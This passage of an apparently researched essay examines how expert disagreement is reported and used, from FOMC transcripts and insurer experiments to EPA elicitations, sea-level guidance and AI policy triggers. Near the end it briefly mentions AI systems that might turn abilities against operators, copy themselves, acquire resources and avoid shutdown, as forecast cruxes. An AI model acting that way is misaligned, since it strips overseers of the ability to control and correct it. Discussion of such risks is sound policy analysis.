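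Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) dealt with this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* by comparing new members with experienced ones. A newcomer has more reputation to make, so publicity should affect newcomers more, while a change in the economy should affect everyone. They measured

(newcomers after − newcomers before) − (veterans after − veterans before).

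For example, if newcomers went from citing 20 figures per meeting to 30 and veterans went from 22 to 27, the estimate would be 10 − 5 = 5 figures per meeting. The three researchers applied this method to the transcripts of Greenspan's whole chairmanship. They sorted the talk into 40 topics using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and counted how often members cited data.

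In the first part of each meeting, where members describe the state of the economy, newcomers began covering more topics and citing more numbers, which suggests they had prepared better. In the second part, where the committee debates what to do, they interjected less and kept to a narrower range of topics. So publicity seems to have improved the prepared speeches and weakened the debate.

To judge which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by whether other members later took up the topics that member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, so the researchers concluded that better preparation probably outweighed conformity. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because members can take up a topic without learning anything from it, and the measure misses objections that nobody made.

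### Why a committee closes ranks

Bauke Visser and Otto Swank (2007) explain in *On Committees of Experts* why members might hide disagreement even when they all want the right decision. In their model, a committee decides whether to adopt a project. Each member has some private information about the project and cares about both the result and looking competent to the public. Competent members tend to see the truth and therefore tend to agree, so public disagreement suggests that somebody is incompetent.

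A simplified version with two members shows the size of the incentive. Each has a 50% chance of being competent. A competent member always knows whether the project is good, and an incompetent one does no better than a coin toss. The two agree with probability 5/8. The chance that a given member is competent rises from 50% to 60% if they agree and falls to 33% if they disagree.

So the two members have a reason to argue in private and then announce that they agree. A public that understands this learns nothing from the announcement and still gives each member a 50% chance of being competent. That is better for them than the 33% they would get by admitting the split, so neither wants to admit it. Visser and Swank also show that concern for reputation can distort the decision itself. If the project looked unpromising beforehand, outsiders will assume that only strong, matching evidence could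 have persuaded the committee to adopt it, so adopting it makes the members look well informed.

Publishing the discussion may not solve this. In *Is Transparency to No Avail?* (2013), Swank and Visser point out that members can meet beforehand to settle matters privately, then stage a polite discussion for the record.

Their account of disagreement holds only if the members share a model of the world. Two competent climate scientists can disagree because they trust different models. A reader who doesn't know that may conclude that one of them is incompetent, and experts who expect this reaction have a motive to move their estimates towards the middle. Publishing the reasons next to the numbers should weaken that motive.

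### Should an elicitation name its experts?

Most of the conformity in these studies arises when people speak in front of one another after a senior person has proposed an answer. Organisers of an elicitation can avoid this by collecting each expert's forecast privately before any discussion, as Morgan advises for climate panels. They can collect a second set afterwards and publish both, which would show how much the discussion changed the forecasts.

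Hiding names from readers protects candour, but it also prevents them from discounting an expert who always gives the same answer or noticing when a habitually calm one becomes alarmed. Readers could still do much of this if each expert kept the same code number across surveys, with forecasts and reasons listed under it. A code won't hide someone on a small panel whose views are well known, so organisers should warn experts of that before they answer. Organisers can also let readers check who was on the panel by publishing a list of names that isn't linked to the answers.

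The better preparation that Hansen and colleagues found is a reason to publish names, but organisers may be able to get it in other ways. An interviewer who knows the literature and asks for reasons gives an expert cause to prepare, even if the public never learns who said what. Nobody has tested whether this works as well as publicity.

The Federal Reserve's members seem to have become more guarded even though they knew the public would wait five years for the transcripts, so delaying release may not be a reliable compromise. Both studies compare a five-year delay with expected secrecy, so they can't show whether immediate release would have been worse. Five years is also too long to withhold AI forecasts, since one made in 2021 would have reached readers in 2026, well after they could have used it.

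Some experts can give their views under their own names more easily than others. Carlsmith's reviewers published named estimates of AI risk, and readers can compare those estimates with the rest of their work. An employee of an AI company may find it harder to say publicly that the company's products have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Organisers could let experts choose whether to be named, but they would then need to report how the named and unnamed answers differ, because the people willing to be named may not be typical.

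Voting records have the same limit as the dots, because the members choose the policy being predicted. A split vote predicts the next decision partly because the same people will make it, and after a 5–4 vote, one member changing their mind is enough to change the outcome. The voting studies therefore show that published disagreement can reveal a group's intentions, but they don't show that minorities are good at predicting events the group doesn't control.

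The studies of candour may carry over better, since experts on any subject care about their reputations. But central bankers also have to defend a joint decision to markets that react within minutes, so they have a practical reason to agree in public that forecasters answering separate questionnaires don't have.

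## How do people respond when they are shown that experts disagree?

In Visser and Swank's model, outsiders take public disagreement within a committee as a sign that at least one member is incompetent. Psychologists and economists have tested how people actually react, mostly by giving them two experts' estimates and varying how much the experts agree.

### Conflict and imprecision

Experts can leave a reader unsure in two ways. They can give different precise numbers, which researchers call conflict, or agree on a range, which researchers call imprecision. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, gave insurers the same problem in both forms. Two modelling firms estimate the yearly chance that a fire, flood or hurricane will severely damage a home:

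| | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Precise agreement | 1% | 1% |
| Imprecision | 0.5% to 2% | 0.5% to 2% |
| Conflict | 0.5% | 2% |

Imprecision and conflict have the same lowest and highest figures here but allow different possibilities. If the firms conflict and one of them is right, the chance is either 0.5% or 2%. If both firms give the range, the chance could also be anything in between. Similarly, a report that experts put AI risk "between 0.12% and 20%" would make a conflict between two camps look like a range they share.

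*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies that compared messages from two equally believable sources. People generally preferred sources who agreed on something vague to sources who contradicted each other, even when both pairs gave equivalent information. Smithson called this preference conflict aversion. People also found the contradicting sources less credible. But when the outcome was bad, they split almost evenly between preferring conflicting messages and preferring vague ones, so the aversion may be weak for forecasts of a catastrophe.

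### What insurers charge

In *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, Cabantous (2007) studied how 78 French actuaries priced insurance. The actuaries charged more when the probability of a loss was uncertain, and more when experts disagreed about that probability than when the experts' estimate was imprecise.

The 2011 experiment used 80 people from American insurance companies, about two-thirds of them actuaries. They said what they would charge, before administrative costs, to cover $100,000 of damage to a home. Each person priced one policy for each hazard, with a different kind of information each time. These are the geometric means of the one-year premiums, which limit the influence of a few very high answers:

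| | Precise agreement | Imprecision | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All hazards | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Overall, premiums were 25% higher under imprecision than under precise agreement, and 30% higher under conflict. The difference between conflict and imprecision was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). For fires, insurers charged about 8% less under conflict than under imprecision (p = 0.049). They charged more under conflict for floods and hurricanes, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each figure for a single hazard comes from fewer than 30 people.

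Part of the extra charge may come from how insurers averaged the estimates rather than from dislike of uncertainty. The 1% on which the firms agreed is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but their plain average is 1.25%. An insurer who used the plain average would expect to pay out $1,250 a year for each home instead of $1,000, a rise of 25%, which is the same as the rise under imprecision. Cabantous and colleagues checked for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but they subtracted $1,125, not the $1,250 that the plain average gives.

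Averaging is probably only part of the explanation, because the median premium rose by more, from $1,000 to $1,500 when the estimates were imprecise and to $1,925 when they conflicted. The $1,925 figure is close to $2,000, the expected loss if the more pessimistic firm is right, so many insurers may have priced for the worse of the two estimates. Officials who see two camps' forecasts might likewise plan for the worse one, which would give the worried camp much more influence than averaging the forecasts would.

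### When an expert sounds certain

Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found the opposite of conflict aversion for one small risk. They asked 61 French engineering students to imagine that they might lose €1,000, and gave them two experts' estimates of the chance. The students then made a series of choices between that gamble and a certain loss, until the researchers had found the certain loss each student considered equally bad. The averages were:

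| Experts' estimates of the chance of losing €1,000 | Equally bad certain loss |
|---|---|
| Both say 10% | €146 |
| Both say 0% to 20% | €221 |
| One says 0%, the other 20% | €102 |

The students would have given up less than half as much to avoid the gamble under conflict as under imprecision. Baillon and colleagues suggest that the students gave more weight to an expert who said 0% than to one who said 20%, because the first sounded sure and the second admitted some doubt. This could explain why the result differs from the insurers', since neither 0.5% nor 2% expresses certainty. When the estimates centred on 30%, 50% or 70%, the students' reactions to conflict and imprecision did not differ significantly.

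A second experiment, with students in Rotterdam, again found that people treated a 10% risk as worse under imprecision than under conflict, but it gave the explanation only weak support. When one expert said 80% and the other 100%, students who were asked directly for the probability gave an average of 91%, one point above the midpoint. The money in both experiments was imaginary, and students received a flat fee.

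If readers do give extra weight to experts who sound certain, a report organised by camp could give too much influence to people with extreme forecasts. One sceptic in the 2023 exercise on AI risk put the probability of catastrophe at 0.0000001%, and readers might take the string of zeros as evidence of knowledge. Baillon and colleagues warn that experts who want to sway a decision would also have a reason to exaggerate how sure they are.

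### One format at a time

Readers of an elicitation usually see the results in only one format, so conflict may bother them less than it bothers people who compare two formats directly. In *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023), people chose between a certain $5 and a lottery with a prize of up to $120. In some lotteries, the chance of winning was a range, such as 25% to 75%. In others, one source gave 25% and another gave 75%. People also chose directly between a lottery with conflicting odds and one with the matching range.

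*Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, which appears to report the same research, found no difference between conflict and imprecision when people compared each lottery with the certain $5. When they saw the two lotteries side by side, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. Experiments that ask people to choose between conflict and imprecision may therefore exaggerate how strongly readers would react to a single report. But the lotteries compared with the $5 all centred on a 50% chance, where Baillon and colleagues' students also reacted similarly to conflict and imprecision, so the finding of no difference may not hold for small probabilities.

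Readers may also see conflict where there is hardly any. In *Conflict and Ambiguity*, Smithson had 395 adults compare pairs of interval estimates. They saw conflict even when one range lay inside the other and both had the same midpoint. For example, one camp might put a risk at 4% to 6% and another at 1% to 9%. The organisers should explain next to the chart that the second camp is less sure, but its range contains the first camp's.

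### Disagreement and trust

The insurers' opinion of the modelling firms depended on whether the insurers expected experts to agree. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires. All 26 who saw precise agreement about fires considered the firms competent, compared with 60% of those who saw conflict. With conflict, the share who thought at least one firm had not done its work well rose from 15% to 44%. For hurricanes, conflict had no clear effect on either judgment. About half of those who saw two identical precise estimates of hurricane risk even thought something was unusual about them. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are surely more like hurricane forecasts than fire statistics, but a reader new to the subject may not know that.

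A survey suggests that the public often associates expert disagreement with incompetence or bias. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) had 342 Americans each rate seven of 56 forecasts on subjects such as crime, health and climate change. Participants rated how often experts disagreed, how competent and biased the experts were, and how complex and random the subject was. People who scored lower on reasoning tests saw more disagreement where they thought experts were less competent. Those who claimed more knowledge of a subject saw more disagreement where they thought experts were biased. Only the group with higher reasoning scores also connected disagreement with complexity and randomness. These are correlations, and nobody was asked directly why experts disagree, so distrust may lead people to notice disagreement as much as the reverse.

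Newer experiments have varied what people are told about the sources. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) showed 100 British and American adults claims from two bloggers about a new medicine, a gamble, a share and a pair of headphones. Some participants read that both bloggers put the chance of a good result at 30% to 70%, while others read that one blogger said 30% and the other 70%. When the bloggers disagreed, participants found them less credible and had a weaker preference for the option. In a later experiment, cancelling out the loss of credibility reduced the effect on preference, so distrust of the sources seems to be partly why people avoid conflict. Bloggers are poor substitutes for a panel of experts, though, because readers have little reason to trust them.

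People's responses also depend on who disagrees. In three experiments with 105 to 110 people each, reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025), participants read an expert's claim followed by someone else's objection. They trusted the original expert more, and found the claim more believable, when the objector had no relevant expertise. A report that groups experts into camps should therefore describe the qualifications of each camp's members.

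Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 studies of how uncertainty in science communication affects trust and belief. Most of the harmful effects came from studies of disagreement, and none of those studies found a positive effect. Admitting other kinds of uncertainty, such as gaps in knowledge, generally made no difference or helped.

This evidence favours imprecision if the organisers only want readers to trust them today, but hiding disagreement can reduce trust later. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial, 328 people read an announcement about COVID-19 vaccines that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. Afterwards, the two groups' intentions to get vaccinated were almost identical. Everyone then read conflicting information, and intentions fell further among those who had read the certain version. The effect was small,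 and the groups ended only 0.2 standard deviations apart (p = 0.07). The trial didn't test pooled forecasts, but an organisation that publishes one confident number could have the same problem when readers learn that its experts were divided.

### Reading a range the way one prefers

A range also lets readers assume that the truth is near whichever end they prefer. Someone told that a risk is between 1% and 20% doesn't know whether the experts consider every value in the range equally likely or most of them improbable. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) found in two studies that people's motives and worldviews affected how likely they thought the different values in such a range were. Differences in numeracy and reasoning ability did not explain the effect, which weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

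Publishing a full distribution for each camp would remove that freedom, since readers could see which values each camp considers likely. But they could still quote the camp they prefer and ignore the other. The 2017 studies don't show which temptation is stronger. If a report does use a range, adding a sentence on how likely the values near each end are would be an easy precaution.

Showing both camps can also mislead people who have no strong preference. The University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016) describes this problem in journalism. On many issues a large majority of experts agree and a few dissent, so quoting one person from each side can make opinion look evenly divided. A report that shows the camps as two curves of equal size could have the same effect, which is another reason to state how many people are in each camp.

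### From two numbers to a report by camp

None of these experiments showed people conflicting forecasts about AI, and none compared a pooled number with the same forecasts grouped by school of thought. Most participants were students or members of the public making hypothetical choices. The insurers most resemble officials, because they price uncertain risks for a living, but their choices were hypothetical too.

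The disagreements were also much simpler than those in the AI exercises. The two modelling firms differed by a factor of four, while the two camps in 2023 differed by a factor of about 170. The insurers could not find out why the firms disagreed, such as whether one had left out recent data or assumed a warmer climate. An argument map or a list of cruxes is meant to supply those reasons. Knowing them might restore some of readers' trust by showing that competent people can disagree, or it might give readers more material for dismissing the side they dislike.

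A direct test would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could offer every participant the precaution from the earlier example, which removes the risk and costs 5% of what a catastrophe would destroy. One group would see only the pooled estimate of 10%, another would see the camps' forecasts of 0.12% and 20%, and a third would see those forecasts and the main crux between the camps. The researchers would compare how many people in each group bought the precaution, how much they trusted the experts, and whether they could say what the experts disagreed about.

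Such a test would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% in the share who buy. Few organisations could recruit 1,200 policymakers, but they would need fewer if they gave each official several unrelated cases in different formats, as Cabantous and colleagues did with the insurers.

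## Have decision-makers used outputs that keep experts apart?

An official who receives two camps' forecasts of AI risk, 0.12% and 20%, doesn't always need to know which is right. Both camps would favour a measure that is worth taking if the risk exceeds 0.05%, but they would disagree about one that is worth taking only if the risk exceeds 5%.

The threshold depends on what the measure costs and how well it works. Suppose it costs K and removes a share r of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L. It is worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe is above

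p* = K / (r × L).

As an invented example, let K be $1 billion and L be $1,000 trillion. If the measure removes 0.2% of the risk, the threshold is 0.05%. If it removes only 0.002%, the threshold is 5%. Disagreement about whether a policy works can therefore matter almost as much as the 170-fold gap between the camps. A survey limited to the chance of catastrophe won't measure this disagreement.

Rosenberg and colleagues quote one sceptic in the 2023 collaboration who reasoned in much the same way, thinking "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. That is right for any measure worth taking even at a 1% chance, but it would be wrong for one with such large drawbacks that it makes sense only above 10%, as a long worldwide halt to AI development might be.

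### Changing a belief and changing a choice

The value of information, as the AI exercises define it, measures how much an answer would change a forecast. An official may care more about its decision value, which is how much better they expect to do by choosing after they hear the answer. Take again the precaution that removes the whole risk at a cost c, given as a share of what the catastrophe would destroy. Someone who buys it loses c, and someone who doesn't loses P(U) on average, so a sensible buyer takes whichever is smaller. The decision value of a crux C is

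min(c, P(U)) − [P(C) × min(c, P(U|C)) + P(not C) × min(c, P(U|not C))].

In the earlier worked examples, the worried forecaster would move from 25% to either 6.2% or 29.7%, and the sceptic from 1% to either 3.37% or 0.41%. Each gave the event a 20% chance. These are the decision values of their cruxes, as a share of what the catastrophe would destroy:

| Cost of the precaution | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
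|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.27% |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.76% | 0 |

The amount each crux would change beliefs doesn't depend on the precaution's cost, but most of the entries are zero because an answer can change the choice only if the cost lies between the two forecasts that could result. That range is 6.2% to 29.7% for the worried forecaster and 0.41% to 3.37% for the sceptic. The ranges don't overlap, so there is no cost at which both would want an answer before deciding. Organisers who rank cruxes for a particular decision should therefore find out that decision's threshold first.

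### Twelve experts and a clean-air rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has kept experts' judgments separate throughout an official calculation about fine particles, which are no more than 2.5 micrometres across and come from sources such as power plants and engines. According to the elicitation report in the agency's online archive (EPA, 2020), avoided early deaths made up 85% to 95% of the monetary benefits in its main assessments of the Clean Air Act. The National Research Council had advised EPA to use probability distributions for its main uncertainties and to elicit them from experts where data were limited or conflicting.

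After a pilot with five experts, EPA's contractors interviewed twelve in 2006. Each gave a probability distribution for how much the US death rate would fall if the average concentration of particles fell slightly. Roman and colleagues (2008) reported in *Environmental Science & Technology* that ten of the twelve were at least 90% sure that the particles cause deaths. The other two put the chance at 70% and 35%.

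EPA ran each of these distributions separately through the rest of its method instead of pooling them. *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations* (Milford, 2026) breaks that method into three steps: estimating how much a rule reduces people's exposure, how many deaths and illnesses that prevents, and what preventing them is worth. The experts differed on the second step. In a hypothetical region with 100,000 deaths a year, an expert who expects a rule to cut deaths by 1% predicts 1,000 fewer deaths. At $12 million per death prevented, the value EPA has used recently, the benefit is $12 billion. An expert who expects a 0.2% cut predicts 200 fewer deaths, for a benefit of $2.4 billion.

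EPA's final analysis of its 2006 particle standards put the yearly benefits in 2020 at $9 billion to $76 billion, depending on which expert's judgments it used. The benefits exceeded the estimated cost of $5.4 billion under all twelve experts' judgments, so their disagreement did not affect whether the standards passed a cost-benefit test. But these are average benefits, and the lowest figure probably came from the expert who gave only a 35% chance of a causal link, and who therefore thought cleaner air would more likely than not save nobody.

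The law did not allow EPA to use the elicitation to choose the standards. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards, so the comparison was there to inform the public and to meet a presidential order. The timing also suggests that the elicitation did not help EPA choose. The head of EPA signed the standards on 21 September 2006, and *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006), which summarizes the outside reviews of the elicitation, is dated eight days later. (Granger Morgan was one of the six reviewers.) GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, also noted in July 2006 that EPA considered the estimates in its draft analysis too uncertain to put in the executive summary.

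The same twelve judgments came closer to mattering in 2008. Measures against ozone also reduce fine particles, so EPA used the elicitation again, alongside published studies, to estimate the benefits of a new ozone standard. It announced benefits of $2 billion to $19 billion a year and costs of $7.6 billion to $8.5 billion. This time the costs fell within the range of benefits, so a reader would have needed to know which judgments produced the low figures. Some of the spread in benefits came from different studies of ozone itself, not from the particle experts. The law again barred EPA from considering costs when it set the standard.

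By 2024, EPA's low and high estimates for a proposed rule on industrial turbines came from two large health studies instead of experts. In January 2026, the agency published a weaker final rule and estimated its costs but not its health benefits. It argued that its past practice had given the public a "false sense of precision". Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who denied that leaving out a dollar value meant ignoring people's health, and reports that EPA will resume the estimates once its models are good enough. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* disputes the agency's reasoning, and Milford expects cost-only analysis to lead to rules that allow more pollution.

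Nothing suggests that the 2006 elicitation led to this change. If false precision was the problem, EPA could have published a wider range, or stated how many deaths the rule would have to prevent to justify its cost.

### What coastal planners did with rival projections

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) traces sea-level projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to regional assessments and then to official planning guidance. Experts disagree most about whether parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could collapse quickly. Those who trust different ice models produce different probability distributions for sea-level rise, and nobody knows how to weight them.

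In its 2013 report, the IPCC gave a "likely" range for sea-level rise and added a caveat that a collapse of Antarctic ice could raise the total by several tenths of a metre. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on those numbers and had no IPCC author to help interpret them. The IPCC meant that the true value had about a 66% chance of falling inside the range, but none of the five assessments read it that way. Four took the chance to be 90%, and one took it to be anywhere from 66% to 100%. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, a reader who assumes 90% would put the chance of exceeding the top of the range at 5% instead of 17%. Four of the assessments considered extra melting in Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as its reason.

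Five is a small number, but specialists wrote these assessments, and a town's planning office would probably have done no better.

For its 2021 report, the IPCC combined several distributions in a "probability box", which runs from the lowest estimate of each percentile to the highest. Suppose one method gives 0.4 metres as its 17th percentile and 0.8 metres as its 83rd, and another gives 0.6 and 1.6. The box runs from 0.4 to 1.6 metres, and under either method the true value has at least a 66% chance of being inside. The IPCC published one box for methods in which it had medium confidence, and a wider one that added an expert elicitation and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse.

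A box includes the pessimistic results but does not show who holds them. For the year 2300 with very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gave a sea-level rise of 9.5 to 16.2 metres, while the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3 metres. A single range of 1.7 to 16.2 metres would also include the values between 6.3 and 9.5 metres, which neither range contains.

California's 2017 assessment listed several percentiles for sea-level rise and, separately, an extreme scenario based on a global rise of 2.5 metres by 2100. The 2018 state guidance reproduced the table with boxes around a few columns. Planners were to use the 83rd percentile for projects where flooding would do little harm, and the extreme scenario where it would be intolerable. New Jersey made a similar choice with different cut-offs. County engineers in either state didn't have to judge rival ice models, because the state had already matched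 each projection to a kind of project.

This is documented use, since the separate results changed the numbers in official guidance, but it doesn't show that anyone built a different sea wall. The choice of columns can also go out of date. California's 2024 guidance dropped the extreme scenario and used five others, the highest at about two metres. Kopp and colleagues, several of whom helped write the IPCC's 2021 report, think its format will make planners' work easier, but they say this still has to be tested.

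### The case for "plural and conditional" advice

Andy Stirling, a researcher who had served on British science advisory committees, argued in *Nature* in 2010 that experts should resist pressure to give officials a single answer. He wanted advice to set out several reasonable interpretations of the evidence, which he called "plural" advice, and to state the assumptions and values behind each one, which made it "conditional." He cited 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many reported very narrow uncertainty ranges or none, but the studies' results differed by orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

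In 1999, with funding from the food company Unilever, Stirling and his colleagues tried the alternative by mapping how leading science advisers ranked policies on genetically modified crops, and how each ranking depended on how the adviser framed the question. Civil servants told him that results in this form would be "absolutely no use", but the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, was enthusiastic when he presented them to her. Stirling concluded that the obstacle was the people around the decision-maker rather than the decision-maker herself. He may be right, but he doesn't report anything Mowlam did differently afterwards, and civil servants may know better than a minister at a presentation what someone drafting a regulation will need.

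Stirling's model of good practice was the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. The comparison is limited because the committee's members also vote to set a single interest rate, whereas a scientific panel that presents four interpretations leaves the final choice to someone else.

Critics of plural advice can fairly object that a minister who has already made up her mind can pick the camp that agrees with her and claim scientific support. Stirling answers that single answers are even easier to manipulate, and his 63 studies show that ministers would have this choice even if no committee listed the camps. However, if she cites one convenient study, opponents can point out that it is only one study. If an official panel has listed the same view as reasonable, her choice carries the panel's authority.

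Decision-makers can also use disagreement as an excuse to wait. Stirling thought that committees might decide faster if they stopped spending hours negotiating a common text, but he offered no measurements. A panel can make delay harder to justify by reporting the threshold at which the best action changes. If every interpretation favours a measure, as with the benefits of the 2006 particle standards, there is little reason to wait for the experts to agree.

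I think the most serious objection to plural advice in a small town hall is that it moves work from people who understand the models to people who don't.

 

The five regional assessments show that this can go wrong even among specialists. Stirling would reasonably let elected officials settle questions of value, but whether an ice cliff will collapse is a question of fact. Smith and Stern (2011) recommend that scientists keep talking with policymakers after delivering results, which a national ministry can arrange more easily than a coastal town can.

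Some decisions also need one number. *Expert Judgment for Climate Change Adaptation* (Thompson, Frigg and Helgeson, 2016) describes a Dutch study of how far homes should be from sites that handle toxic chemicals such as chlorine and ammonia. Nobody can test lethal doses on people, so the researchers asked 27 toxicologists, about five for each chemical. They gave more weight to those who did better on test questions with known answers, and pooled the judgments into one curve per chemical. Regulators could then use the curve to find the distance that met their existing safety standard. That standard had settled the political question of how much risk is acceptable before the experts began. The researchers could also have calculated a distance from each toxicologist's curve, to show whether the pooled curve concealed a serious dispute.

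### Has anyone in AI policy acted on camps or cruxes?

There seems to be no public record of a government, funder or laboratory changing a decision because a study reported AI forecasts by camp or identified a crux. Officials rarely explain which reports influenced them, so there may be cases nobody has written about. Open Philanthropy funded the 2023 collaboration, but that doesn't mean it acted on the results.

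One funder tried to connect its beliefs to its spending. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that shifted its probabilities about AI far enough, and said such a shift would change how it gave away money. The cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund collapsed that November, before the contest closed, so it is unknown whether the fund would have followed through.

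The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is AI's closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues convey disagreement mostly in words. They write that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, and that losing control would depend on what the systems can do, whether they would use those abilities against their operators, and whether their environment would allow it. They also describe several possible paths for AI progress up to 2030, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration.

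This gives a minister some of what an argument map would, since it separates the points on which loss of control depends. It doesn't sort the contributors into camps or give each camp's probability of loss of control, so the minister can't tell which policies all the camps would support. The report also makes no policy recommendations. Many governments have cited its predecessors, but governments can cite a report or welcome it in a summit statement without using any of its findings in a law or budget.

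### Turning a crux into a trigger

If-then commitments are the closest that policy comes to using cruxes. In these, a developer states in advance what it will do if an AI system shows a particular dangerous ability. Holden Karnofsky argued for them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that users couldn't easily get that help. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds of this kind.

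Two camps can sign the same commitment for opposite reasons. In the 2023 study, Flint put the chance that evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown at 1%, and Riley put it at 55%. If the agreed response to that finding costs $1 billion, Flint expects to pay $10 million and Riley $550 million. Flint gives up little by signing, and Riley gets a promise of action in the case that seems most dangerous.

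The camps still have to agree that the response would be worthwhile once the trigger is met. If the trigger question resolved "yes", the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to 1%, and the worried camp's would be 25%. An if-then commitment would suit a measure with a threshold of 0.5%, meaning one worth taking only if the risk is at least that high, because the sceptics would reject it now but accept it after a "yes". They would reject a measure with a 5% threshold even then, while both camps would already accept one with a 0.05% threshold, so a trigger would only delay it. On these figures, the trigger produces new agreement only for measures with thresholds between 0.12% and 1%.

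At least one company has acted on such a trigger. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against theft and misuse because it could not rule out that the model had passed a threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote the threshold itself, without negotiation between rival camps, and had published the first version of its policy in 2023, before Rosenberg and colleagues published their cruxes. Anthropic acted because it couldn't rule the ability out, whereas the crux in the 2023 study counts as "yes" only if evaluators conclude that the abilities are there, so forecasts of one can't simply be reused for the other.

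Triggers are easier to use in flood planning than in AI policy. Kopp and colleagues describe "adaptation pathways", in which a city starts with measures it is unlikely to regret and decides in advance what to do as the water nears certain levels. London's plan for the Thames Estuary works roughly like this. People who disagree about Antarctica can agree to the same plan, because when they act depends on tide gauge readings. Dangerous AI abilities can't be measured as reliably. A test may miss an ability because the evaluators didn't try hard enough to bring it out, so an if-then commitment also has to specify who runs the tests, how hard they must try, and what happens if the result is unclear.
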